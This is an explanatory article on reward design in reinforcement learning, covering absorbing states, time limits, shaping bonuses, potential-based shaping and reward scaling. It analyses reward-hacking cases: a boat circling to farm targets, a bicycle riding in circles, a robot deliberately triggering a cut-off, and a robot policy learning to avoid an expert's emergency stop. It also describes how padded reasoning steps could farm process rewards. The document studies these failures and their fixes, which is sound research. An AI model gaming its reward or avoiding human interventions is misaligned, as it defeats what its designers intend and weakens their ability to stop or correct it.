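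If the discriminator in the three-state task cannot tell the expert from the agent after the episode ends, r_a = 0.301. With the other rewards unchanged, the expert's route returns 0.77 + 0.99² × 30.1, or about 30.3. The route with one loop returns 1.06 + 0.99⁴ × 30.1, or about 30.0, and looping forever returns only 15.1. Every episode is now infinitely long, and a constant reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length.

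With this change, DAC quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations. The value of the absorbing state can be computed directly from the formula or learned by bootstrapping, and Kostrikov and colleagues found the direct computation much less stable. At γ = 0.99, it turns an error of 0.1 in r_a into an error of 9.9 in the learning target.

To match the expert's endings, the agent must also be able to end episodes as the expert did. In two of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, human demonstrators stopped whenever they considered the job done, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. The always-positive reward worked best with these human demonstrations, whereas log D − log(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from trained agents.

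### Several ways to end an episode

DAC has a more basic difficulty when an episode can end in either success or failure. If all endings lead to the same absorbing state, the reward afterwards is the same for both. The discriminator can give a low reward for stepping into a lava pit, but only for that one step, and an endless series of absorbing-state rewards follows.

Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ended the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ended it, but only opening the red one counted as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent had to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode either way. DistShift had lava next to the route. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

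| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, discriminator untrained | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

DAC's 26% on GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, which learns only from the agent's latest behaviour, while the original also reuses old experience. That change may explain some of the shortfall, since their version was also slow on DoorKey, which has only one ending.

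The last row is their own proposal, which they call a neutral reward because it can take either sign. With an ideal discriminator, an expert step earns R and any other step earns −R. An agent that loops just before the goal collects −R + γR − γ²R + …, which equals −R/(1 + γ), or about −R/2, while finishing earns R. Ending the episode with a wrong step earns −R, which is also less than finishing earns.

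Episode lengths fit this account. With the always-positive reward, agents reached the time limit in every task. In GoToDoor, the always-negative reward produced shorter episodes than the neutral one but fewer successes, as one would expect if some agents took the nearest exit. However, the gap in success was small, with 97% for the neutral reward and 93% for the always-negative one, a difference of two or three episodes out of 60.

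The neutral reward is also less neutral in practice than it would be with an ideal discriminator. The discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert, so most of the agent's early rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents trained with this formula often learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Later, when the agent copies well, D is close to 0.5 and the reward is close to 0, which gives a walking robot little reason to stay upright. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks with a goal, where this weakness would not appear.

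### Testing for the bias

A benchmark can hide the bias if its episodes all reward survival or all reward speed. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes two tests that require opposite behaviour. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or leave for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so an agent that imitates an expert correctly should stay in the first and leave in the second.

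Of three public implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Someone who tried only one implementation on one test could have concluded either that the algorithm works perfectly or that it is useless.

A method that learns rewards from comparisons of short segments failed differently, and its results varied from run to run between random and expert level. In these tests, every segment of a given length has the same total reward. Comparing segments therefore gives no information about the reward, as Knox and colleagues' argument about constants predicts, and the agent kept the random reward function it started with.

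An agent can end its episodes early even when its reward is not biased. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, the agent moves through a grid with a goal and some pits that end the episode. When falling into a pit earned +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all 10 runs. The best policy still went to the goal, which gave a return of 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for a pit. But the pits were closer, and the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Only a comparison with the best possible return could reveal that the agent had failed to learn.

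### Underestimating the end on purpose

The default of zero causes the same trouble when the designer writes the reward. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, argues that it is worse for an agent to overvalue a failure, which may teach it to fail on purpose, than to undervalue an ending, which makes it explore more than necessary. His method therefore undervalues all endings.

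At a terminal state, the usual target is just the last reward, r. Kobayashi uses r + γV(s′) − U, where V(s′) estimates the final state's value as if the episode had continued, and U is a nonnegative penalty. With γ = 0.99 and his default setting, U is about an eighth of the sum of two gaps. The first is the change in the value estimate over the last step. The second is the gap between the estimate before that step and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. Both gaps shrink when the agent comes to rest, as a robot arm does at its target, so the penalty mostly affects abrupt endings such as falls.

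He tested the method on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to balance. He first subtracted 10 from each reward to make them all negative. With the zero default, two learning algorithms both scored about 36. With the deliberate underestimate, they scored 6,020 and 8,132. When he treated the fall as an ordinary step with no penalty, one algorithm scored 61 and the other 6,443.

He also ran the three variants on a real robot with five joints, hanging from a bar, that had to swing in a coordinated way. All its rewards were negative, and a motor current above 1 ampere triggered a cut-off that ended the episode. With the zero default, the robot learned to trigger the cut-off as fast as possible, because zero was better than further negative rewards. When the cut-off counted as an ordinary step, the robot kept triggering it, since the reward did not depend on current. Only the underestimate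 produced the swinging motion, but each variant had just three training runs.

The method is a heuristic, and Kobayashi reports cases where it did not help. On an arm-reaching task with negative rewards, where ending the episode soon was best, one algorithm scored −11.4 with the method and −8.6 with the zero default. On two tasks with rare rewards, the method scored no better than simpler treatments. He attributes this to too much exploration in one task and too little in the other.

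Failures can inflate estimates even in methods without a conventional reward. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by predicting which states will follow an action. The training examples come only from the states before a failure, so a trajectory that is about to fail contributes its few remaining states as if they were its whole future. The overestimate grows as the failure gets closer. If the examples are weighted by γ = 0.99 per step, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 1.6 when the failure is 100 steps away and more than 10 when it is 10 steps away.

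### When the clock runs out

Many episodes end only because the designer stopped them after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a robot earns +1 per step and never falls. With γ = 0.99, the true value of every state is 100. On an ordinary step, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the software treats the time limit as a true ending, the target for the last step is 1. The robot can't observe how many steps remain, so the same state sometimes has a target of 100 and sometimes 1, and its estimated value settles between the two.

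In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) propose two remedies, depending on why the time limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit only makes training more convenient, the target at the cut-off should include the estimated value of the state the agent has reached, as on any other step.

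They compare the two remedies in a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move, and a limit of three steps. With neither remedy, the agent always heads for the nearer goal, even if it can't arrive in time. With the remaining time as an input, the agent stays put when both goals are out of reach. With the corrected target, it always heads for the more valuable goal, which is the right behavior if the time limit won't apply later.

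Choosing the wrong remedy visibly changes how agents behave. Hopper agents whose input included the time left in a 300-step episode learned to throw themselves forward at the last moment, which gained distance but ended in a fall. Agents with the corrected target trained on episodes of only 200 steps and could then hop for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time. But the correction relies on a good value estimate at the cut-off. If short episodes always start in the same place, the agent may never learn about the states beyond the cut-off, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

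Another option is to let episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are negligible, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, cutting off the rewards after n extra steps loses at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ of discounted reward. Getting this below 1 takes 459 extra steps, which is a large addition when episodes are short.

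In 2020, *Learning to Locomote* still listed the handling of time limits among the details that researchers often overlooked or left undocumented, although handling them correctly clearly improved results on simulated walking robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between episodes that truly end and those that are cut off the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

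An agent usually cannot prevent a time limit, so treating one as a true ending mainly corrupts the value estimates. When interruptions depend on what the agent does, the same mistake can give the agent an incentive to avoid them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) covers robots that train under an expert who can press an emergency stop. When the software treated each stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. This happened even when the additional reward for avoiding stops was set to zero, because a stop still cut off all the rewards that would have followed. The fix, as with time limits, was to end the episode at the stop but include the value of the state the robot had reached in the learning target.

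## Bonuses for progress that can be collected in a loop

A designer could avoid step penalties and survival bonuses by using a sparse reward, which here means 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This matches what the designer wants, but Booth, Knox and colleagues note that sparse rewards can be hard to learn from, and that experts often replace them with more frequent ones found by trial and error. Learning can be hard because an untrained agent may never succeed, and until it does, it receives only rewards of 0. On the 20-state path described earlier, where any wrong move sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random needs about two million steps to reach the goal.

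An extra reward halfway along that path would cut the total from two million steps to about 14,000. The agent would find the extra reward after about 2,000 steps. Once it could repeat the first ten moves reliably, it would need about a thousand attempts at the other ten, or about 12,000 steps including the walk to the halfway point each time. Adding rewards for partial progress is called reward shaping. It goes wrong when the agent can make some progress, undo it, and collect the same bonus again.

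### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that one neural network kept the balance while another steered, and that the goal was 1,000 metres from the start and could be reached by any route. An agent rewarded only on arrival would have had to ride that kilometre by luck before learning anything about where to go.

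In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They remarked that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

Suppose the agent gets 1 point for every metre by which it reduces its distance to the goal, with no discounting. (The real formula may have been different.) On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer to the goal and the other half takes it back. Each lap is 126 metres long and earns 40 points. The straight ride ends after earning 1,000 points, so the circling bicycle overtakes it after 25 laps, or 3.1 kilometres. Larger circles give the same result, because a circle of any size earns one point for every π metres of riding. A prize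 of 1,000 points for arriving would only delay this to 6.3 kilometres.

Discounting favours the straight ride, which earns its points about three times as fast. Endless circling has the higher return only if a reward received at the time of arrival keeps more than about 68% of its value after discounting. If the agent discounts more heavily than this and still circles, it has not learned the best policy. The one-sided bonus may be part of the reason, since an agent that can barely steer still earns something on every lap.

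### A boat that outscored people without finishing

The best-known case of this kind is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei that describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route and are not directly rewarded for progress around the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

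The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was still 20% higher on average than that of human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. The agent had therefore learned the task very well, as defined by the score, and more training would not have made it return to racing.

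Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate how a shaping reward can change the best policy. The description fits the bicycle better, because Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus to a task that already had a goal. According to OpenAI, the boat was rewarded only for hitting targets. This difference limits which remedies can work for the boat.

OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could learn from demonstrations, since almost any human player would try to finish the course. People could rate the agent's episodes, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games what racing games usually reward. OpenAI warned that this last approach could mislead an agent that had played many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road. It might wrongly conclude that leaving the road is also unimportant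 where the consequences are much more serious.

### How large the finishing prize must be

An obvious response is to make finishing worth more than circling. Suppose that an agent can collect a bonus of 1 immediately and then again every 10 steps, for as long as it likes. The return from doing so forever is

1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ¹⁰),

which is about 10.5 for γ = 0.99 and about 100 for γ = 0.999. If the agent could instead finish in n steps and receive a prize P, finishing would return γⁿP. The table gives the smallest prize that makes finishing the better choice when the finish is 50 steps away and there are no bonuses on the way.

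| γ | Return from endless looping | Prize needed at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 298 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 17 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 1,005 |

From γ = 0.99 upwards, the prize has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead the agent looks, to keep looping from being the best policy. If a designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to help the agent plan further ahead but leaves the prize at 50, looping becomes the best policy. Lowering γ does not reliably prevent this either. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth very little, but a prize 50 steps away is worth even less unless it is enormous.

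Each lap also delays the prize by 10 steps. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the prize's current value by nearly 10%, and the agent should finish at once if that reduction is more than the bonus of 1. Without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, so doing another lap before finishing always increases the total reward. Therefore, no finite prize is large enough to make finishing at once the best choice, and there is no best policy.

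A time limit only partly fixes this. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, a prize of more than 100 for finishing is better than looping until time runs out. But an agent that knows how much time is left can earn even more by looping for 950 steps, collecting about 95 bonuses, and then heading for the finish.

### Limiting how often a bonus is given

The designer could instead restrict the bonuses. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trains agents to find their way through street-level panoramas to within 100 metres of a goal. To make the goal easier to find, agents get early rewards that rise from zero at 200 metres away towards the full goal reward at 100 metres. To prevent agents from collecting these rewards repeatedly around the goal, each panorama gives its early reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer.

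The rules stop endless loops, but the paper concedes that an agent may still earn slightly more by taking a longer route. If panoramas were 10 metres apart on a direct approach, the early rewards from the nine between 200 and 100 metres would total 4.5 times the goal reward, and a winding approach that passes more panoramas could give more. The paper leaves early rewards out of its reported results so that an agent cannot appear better at navigating just because it collected more of them.

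### Rewarding changes in potential

A simpler way to repair the bicycle's reward is to deduct a point for every metre ridden away from the goal. A lap then earns 40 points and loses 40. More generally, in tasks without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero, according to a lecture from Brown University (2024).

The general version is the result from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the first section used to repair the corridor. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the original reward,

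F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this cannot change the best policy, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, after multiplication by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first state and the last (mathematicians call such a sum telescoping), and what remains is

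γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If terminal states have a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, shaping changes the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays best, and a policy within 1 point of the best stays within 1 point of it.

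A 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives an example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions to a goal. Each step earns −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100. There is no discounting. The table compares two changes to these rewards. One adds a plain bonus of 3 for each step forward except the last, and the other uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 0 for the goal.

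| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Plain bonus of 3, except on the last step | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potential | +2 | −4 | −2 | 97 |

With the plain bonus, going back and forth earns 1 point each time, so the bicycle can exceed any total by repeating it enough times. The potential still gives +2 for a step forward, so it encourages a beginner just as much, but going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did originally.

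For the boat, the designer would first have to replace the game's score with a reward for finishing, and could then use the number of different targets hit so far as the potential. The first hit on a target raises the potential by 1, and hitting it again changes nothing. Suppose the boat has hit three targets and keeps circling past them. At γ = 0.99, each ten-step lap contributes a shaping reward of 3γ¹⁰ − 3, or about −0.29. Over an endless episode, these losses cancel what the boat gained from its first three hits, so the shaping rewards add up to zero.

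This works only if the state includes a record of which targets the boat has hit. The 1999 paper used a similar approach in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The state included the flags already collected, and the potential rose with each one.

### Conditions on the potential

In the bicycle example, the presentation gives the goal a potential of 9 instead of 0. This adds 9 points to every completed episode, which does no harm because there is only one way to finish and no discounting. A nonzero final potential would matter if episodes could also end in failure. Suppose a robot's potential is 10 times the fraction of its route it has covered, and it keeps this potential when it crashes. If it crashes 90% of the way along, it keeps 9 points of shaping reward, before discounting, whereas if it crashes at the start it gets none. If the potential drops to 0 in every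 terminal state, the final step subtracts those 9 points.

Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode. If a time limit exists only for convenience in training, the state at the cut-off is not terminal, so it keeps its potential.

The potential may change over time. The course notes *Reward Shaping* give a version with a separate potential Φ_t for each time step, where the shaping term becomes γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s) and the sum telescopes as before. However, the designer may not let the bonus depend on anything missing from both the state and the time step, such as whether the agent has already received it.

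Only potential-based shaping rewards are safe in every environment. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in the designer's own environment, but the designer has to check.

### What a potential leaves unsolved

Adding a potential does not change which policy is best under the reward, so it cannot correct a reward that favors a bad policy. If OpenAI had kept the game's score as the reward and added a potential for progress around the course, the total for every policy from the starting line would have changed by the same amount, and circling in the lagoon would still have scored more than racing. Likewise, a potential for getting close to sheep would not change the wolf's 8% threshold. It might help the wolf hunt well enough to pass the threshold, but until then crashing would remain the better choice.

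The potential can also make learning slower. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial value estimates are set to the potential. Under a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. Choosing a potential therefore amounts to choosing the agent's initial value estimates, which Koenig and Simmons also studied, and bad estimates take time to correct.

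If the designer of the four-position example multiplies the potential by 40, the position next to the goal has a potential of 360. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent starts with an estimate of 360 for both moves there. When it steps to the goal, it gets 100 and lowers that estimate to 100. Turning back still has an estimate of 360, so an agent that always picks the higher estimate turns back. Going back and forth loses only 2 points, so the estimate for turning back falls by at most 2 each time, even if each update replaces the old estimate completely. The agent has to turn back about 130 times before it prefers the goal. With the original potential of 9, it would have preferred the goal after reaching it once.

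The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The values left to learn are then all 0, and the agent only has to look one step ahead. But knowing these values would mean the task was already solved, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. In one of the 1999 paper's grid worlds, each step earned −1, and a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The estimate was therefore minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8. Another test used half this potential, which leaves the agent roughly half of each value to learn.

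A potential based on straight-line distance does not account for walls. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the potential first draws the agent towards the wall, and the agent has to learn that the detour is better even though it starts by leading away from the goal.

It is less clear how much potentials help in large problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tests them on a running humanoid robot and notes that earlier reports of faster learning came mostly from grid worlds and other small systems. It also notes that most successful robots were trained with simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

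### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

Developers face the same choice between sparse and frequent rewards when training language models, where each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual reward as 0 for every token until the answer is complete, followed by a score or a check of correctness. They note that this can give a weak learning signal, and that developers commonly set γ to 1 because every answer has a finite length. Without discounting, only the maximum length of the answer limits the total reward from a repeated bonus.

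A process reward model gives more frequent rewards by scoring each step of a solution. Human annotators can grade individual steps to create its training data. To save this expense, some developers have a language model complete a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that these estimated labels are often worse than human ones, and that a filter combining the two kinds improved them.

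How the developer turns these scores into rewards matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 before the model starts writing, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 after the three steps of its solution. If the model receives the estimate as a reward for each step, the solution earns 2.4, plus 1 for a correct answer. Ten extra steps after the second one, each restating what is already established, would leave the estimate at 0.8 and earn another 8, far more than the reward for a correct answer.

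If the model receives only the change in the estimate, the three steps earn 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the padding earns nothing. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that it lacks the requirement that the potential be 0 at terminal states. Without that requirement, a wrong answer with a high final estimate from the process reward model keeps its bonus. Setting the potential to 0 once the answer is complete removes this advantage, and the shaping rewards for any answer to this question then add up to −0.5.

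That also limits how much the shaping can help. Many algorithms for language models judge an answer by comparing its total reward with those of other answers to the same question. A constant of −0.5 cancels out of this comparison, so the potential has no effect on learning. It can help only if the algorithm evaluates each step by the rewards that come after it, or learns value estimates. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all current methods rely on complete returns, and that methods which bootstrap from value estimates remain largely unexplored for language models.

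## Clipping and normalising rewards in Atari games and simulated robots

Rewards can be too large or too small for a neural network to learn from, even when the agent has no loop to exploit and no incentive to end the episode early. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the size of the network's errors and the resulting corrections. An agent tuned for rewards of one size may therefore learn nothing from rewards of another.

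### How reward size affects a network

In a value network with two weights, the first weight, θ, turns an input x into a feature h = θx, and the second, w, turns the feature into a value estimate wh. A training step changes w in proportion to error × h, and θ in proportion to error × w × x. If the targets become 100 times larger, so do the errors, and w must also grow about 100-fold to produce estimates of the right size. The corrections to w are then 100 times larger, in proportion to its new size. The corrections to θ depend on both the error and w, so they become about 10,000 times larger, although θ should still produce the same feature as before.

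Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) derive in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling a deep network's targets doubles the updates to its last layer and quadruples the updates to the layers below. Updates this large can move the weights into regions where the errors are high.

Reward size can also stop parts of a network from learning. A sigmoid or tanh unit has a bounded output that barely changes when its input is far from zero. Almost no gradient then passes through the unit, which is said to be saturated. The widely used ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output has no upper limit, but if its input is negative for all the data, the unit passes on no gradient and is called dead.

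Popular optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which cancels any constant factor in the gradients. This only partly solves the problem of reward scale, because multiplying the rewards does not simply multiply a value network's gradients, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *ANS*. Suppose the network's estimate is 1 for each of two states, and the targets are 0.5 and 2. The first estimate is too high and the second is too low. If the rewards are 10 times larger, the targets are 5 and 20, so both estimates are too low and both corrections push them upward.

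### Rescaling rewards for simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested how multiplying rewards by a constant factor affects DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. Earlier researchers had often used a factor of 0.1 to get better results. Henderson and colleagues found that the factor could have a large effect, but not a consistent one across robots and factors. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, changed how the factor affected the results. They took this as a sign that the problem comes from training deep networks by gradients.

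The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about smaller differences. Henderson and colleagues ran another algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Their experiments on reward scale also used five runs per setting, which is too few to choose between two similar scale factors. A complete failure to learn is less likely to be due to chance.

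Wu and colleagues found that larger rewards usually helped when the networks used ReLU. They tested DDPG and A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a value network. To isolate the value network, they multiplied the rewards it learned from by a constant and divided its estimates by the same constant before using them to train the policy. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, A2C did not reach a satisfactory solution when they halved the rewards. Multiplying rewards by 5 or 10 usually did no harm and sometimes helped a lot.

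Halving the rewards also tended to produce more dead units. The proposed explanation is that smaller targets push a unit's output down, which lowers the constant term in its input until the input is negative for all the data. Raising the learning rate produced more dead units but raising the reward scale did not, so learning rate and reward scale are not interchangeable in a deep network.

They then built an automatic search that multiplies the rewards by 8 for as long as performance improves, then reduces them by a tenth at a time. It also adjusts the network after each change to avoid starting from scratch. A ReLU unit doubles its output when its input doubles, so in a network with three layers, doubling all the weights and multiplying the layers' constant terms by 2, 4 and 8 makes every estimate exactly 8 times larger. The table shows average returns over five runs with A2C.

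| Robot | Original rewards | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,133 | 3,690 |
| Hopper | 1,342 | 1,533 |
| Walker2d | 45 | 1,760 |
| Swimmer | 12 | 115 |
| Ant | −16 | 1,001 |

On Walker2d and Ant, the agent had learned almost nothing from the original rewards. The best factors were below 64 but usually above 1, so they enlarged the rewards, whereas the customary factor of 0.1 shrinks them. The right factor evidently depends on the size of the environment's original rewards, which varies widely. Henderson and colleagues mention that rewards can reach the millions in HumanoidStandup, a standard robot task.

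The scale of rewards can matter even without a neural network. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) tested a simple A2C agent that stored a separate estimate for each state in a chain of nine. The agent started in the middle, lost a point for moving left, and earned rewards for moving right that grew as it got further right. After 5,000 steps it did well with rewards at their original size, but its performance fell rapidly when they were much smaller or larger. The agent had no units that could saturate or die, so the size of its updates must have been responsible. Hessel and colleagues note that choosing a new learning rate for each reward scale would also have worked in a problem this small.

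Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, depends on reward scale for another reason. It maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random, which encourages exploration. The resulting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α is the temperature (Sun and colleagues also give this formula). As with a fixed KL penalty, only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, so multiplying the rewards by 5 has the same effect as dividing α by 5. If the rewards are so small that two actions differ in value by only 0.1, an agent with α = 1 chooses the better one with odds of only about 1.1 to 1. The first version kept α fixed and left users to set the reward scale, which acted as an inverse temperature. Later versions usually adjust α during training to keep the randomness near a target.

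### Clipping the score

A designer training an agent for one robot can search for a good reward scale, but this is much less convenient when one program has to learn many tasks. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), which learned a varied set of Atari games using the same settings for every game. The reward was the increase in the game's score. In Pong this is never more than 1 point at a time, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN therefore clipped every reward and prediction error to the range from −1 to 1.

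Ms. Pac-Man also earns 10 points for each ordinary pellet. Suppose that catching a 1,600-point ghost takes as long as eating five pellets. The ghost adds 1,600 points to the game's score and the pellets add 50, but clipping reduces each reward to 1, so the agent receives 1 for the ghost and 5 for the pellets. The best policy under the clipped reward therefore ignores the ghost. An agent that does so has learned the task it was trained on, so a better algorithm would not make it chase the ghost.

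When all nonzero rewards are at least 1, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good heuristic for Atari games, but say it does not generalise to other domains and can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

Even with clipped rewards, returns can differ greatly between games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) points out that returns also depend on how often rewards arrive. If γ = 0.99 and the episode never ends, a clipped reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 100. The same reward on every hundredth step, starting with the first, gives 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 1.6. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so a designer can't correct for these differences in advance.

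### Pop-Art, step by step

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove the clipping and let the agent learn from the real score. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps the learning targets at a standard size by subtracting a running mean μ and dividing by a running standard deviation σ. The network outputs a normalised estimate n(s) for each state s, and the actual value estimate is

σ × n(s) + μ.

The last layer computes n(s) = w·h(s) + b, where h(s) stands for the features from the layers below. Learning from one target Y then takes four steps:

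1. Compute the target Y in the game's own units, by adding the reward to γ times the actual value estimate for the next state.
2. Update the statistics. With a small rate β, the new mean is (1 − β)μ + βY. The method keeps a running mean of Y² in the same way, and the new σ² is this mean minus the square of the new μ.
3. Correct the last layer, replacing w with (σ/σ_new)w and b with (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
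4. Compare n(s) with the normalised target (Y − μ_new)/σ_new, and train the whole network on the difference.

In the name "preserving outputs precisely, while adaptively rescaling targets", the first half refers to the third step. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 10 and n(s) = 2, so the estimate is 20. Then the agent discovers larger rewards, and over time the statistics move to μ = 50 and σ = 100. Without a correction, the estimate for this state would jump to 100 × 2 + 50 = 250, although nothing new has happened there. The correction changes n(s) to (20 − 50)/100 = −0.3, so the estimate stays at 100 × (−0.3) + 50 = 20. The estimates for all other states also stay the same, including those the agent has not visited for a long time.

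The statistics must also be updated before the target is normalised. Suppose β is 0.0001 and every target has been 0 until the agent earns 1,600 points for a ghost. Updating the statistics first raises σ to about 16, so the normalised target is just under 100. A first reward of 1.6 million would give the same normalised target. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that with this β no normalised target can exceed 100 in size, whatever the rewards are.

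### Mixed results for Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that replacing clipping with Pop-Art did not reduce overall performance on the Atari games. Performance on individual games varied more, and Wu and colleagues point out that the reported scores fell in nearly half of the games.

Pop-Art has a much clearer advantage when a single network has to learn all the games, because games with large returns produce large updates that crowd out the rest. Hessel and colleagues gave each of 57 games its own μ, σ and value output, but used one policy for all of them and did not give the policy a game label. They compared this agent with IMPALA, the same agent without Pop-Art. The scores are medians over the games, with 0% for random play and 100% for a human player.

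| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without normalisation, the agent trained on the original scores was hardly better than random play on the median game. Pop-Art also nearly doubled the score when rewards were clipped. Clipping had already put each reward between −1 and 1, so differences in how often the games give rewards must matter a good deal.

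For agents trained on one game at a time, however, Hessel and colleagues found in 2019 that clipping worked better than Pop-Art. They trained A2C agents on each of the 57 games, with eight runs per game. Agents that learned from raw scores did much worse than those using either method, even with an optimiser and a limit on gradient size that should have offset some of the differences in scale. Since Pop-Art and clipping both deal with scale, Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping may also help by changing the objective, because frequent scoring is often a good guide to playing well. Pop-Art still did clearly better on several games, such as Centipede, where the agent with clipped rewards got stuck in a worse way of playing.

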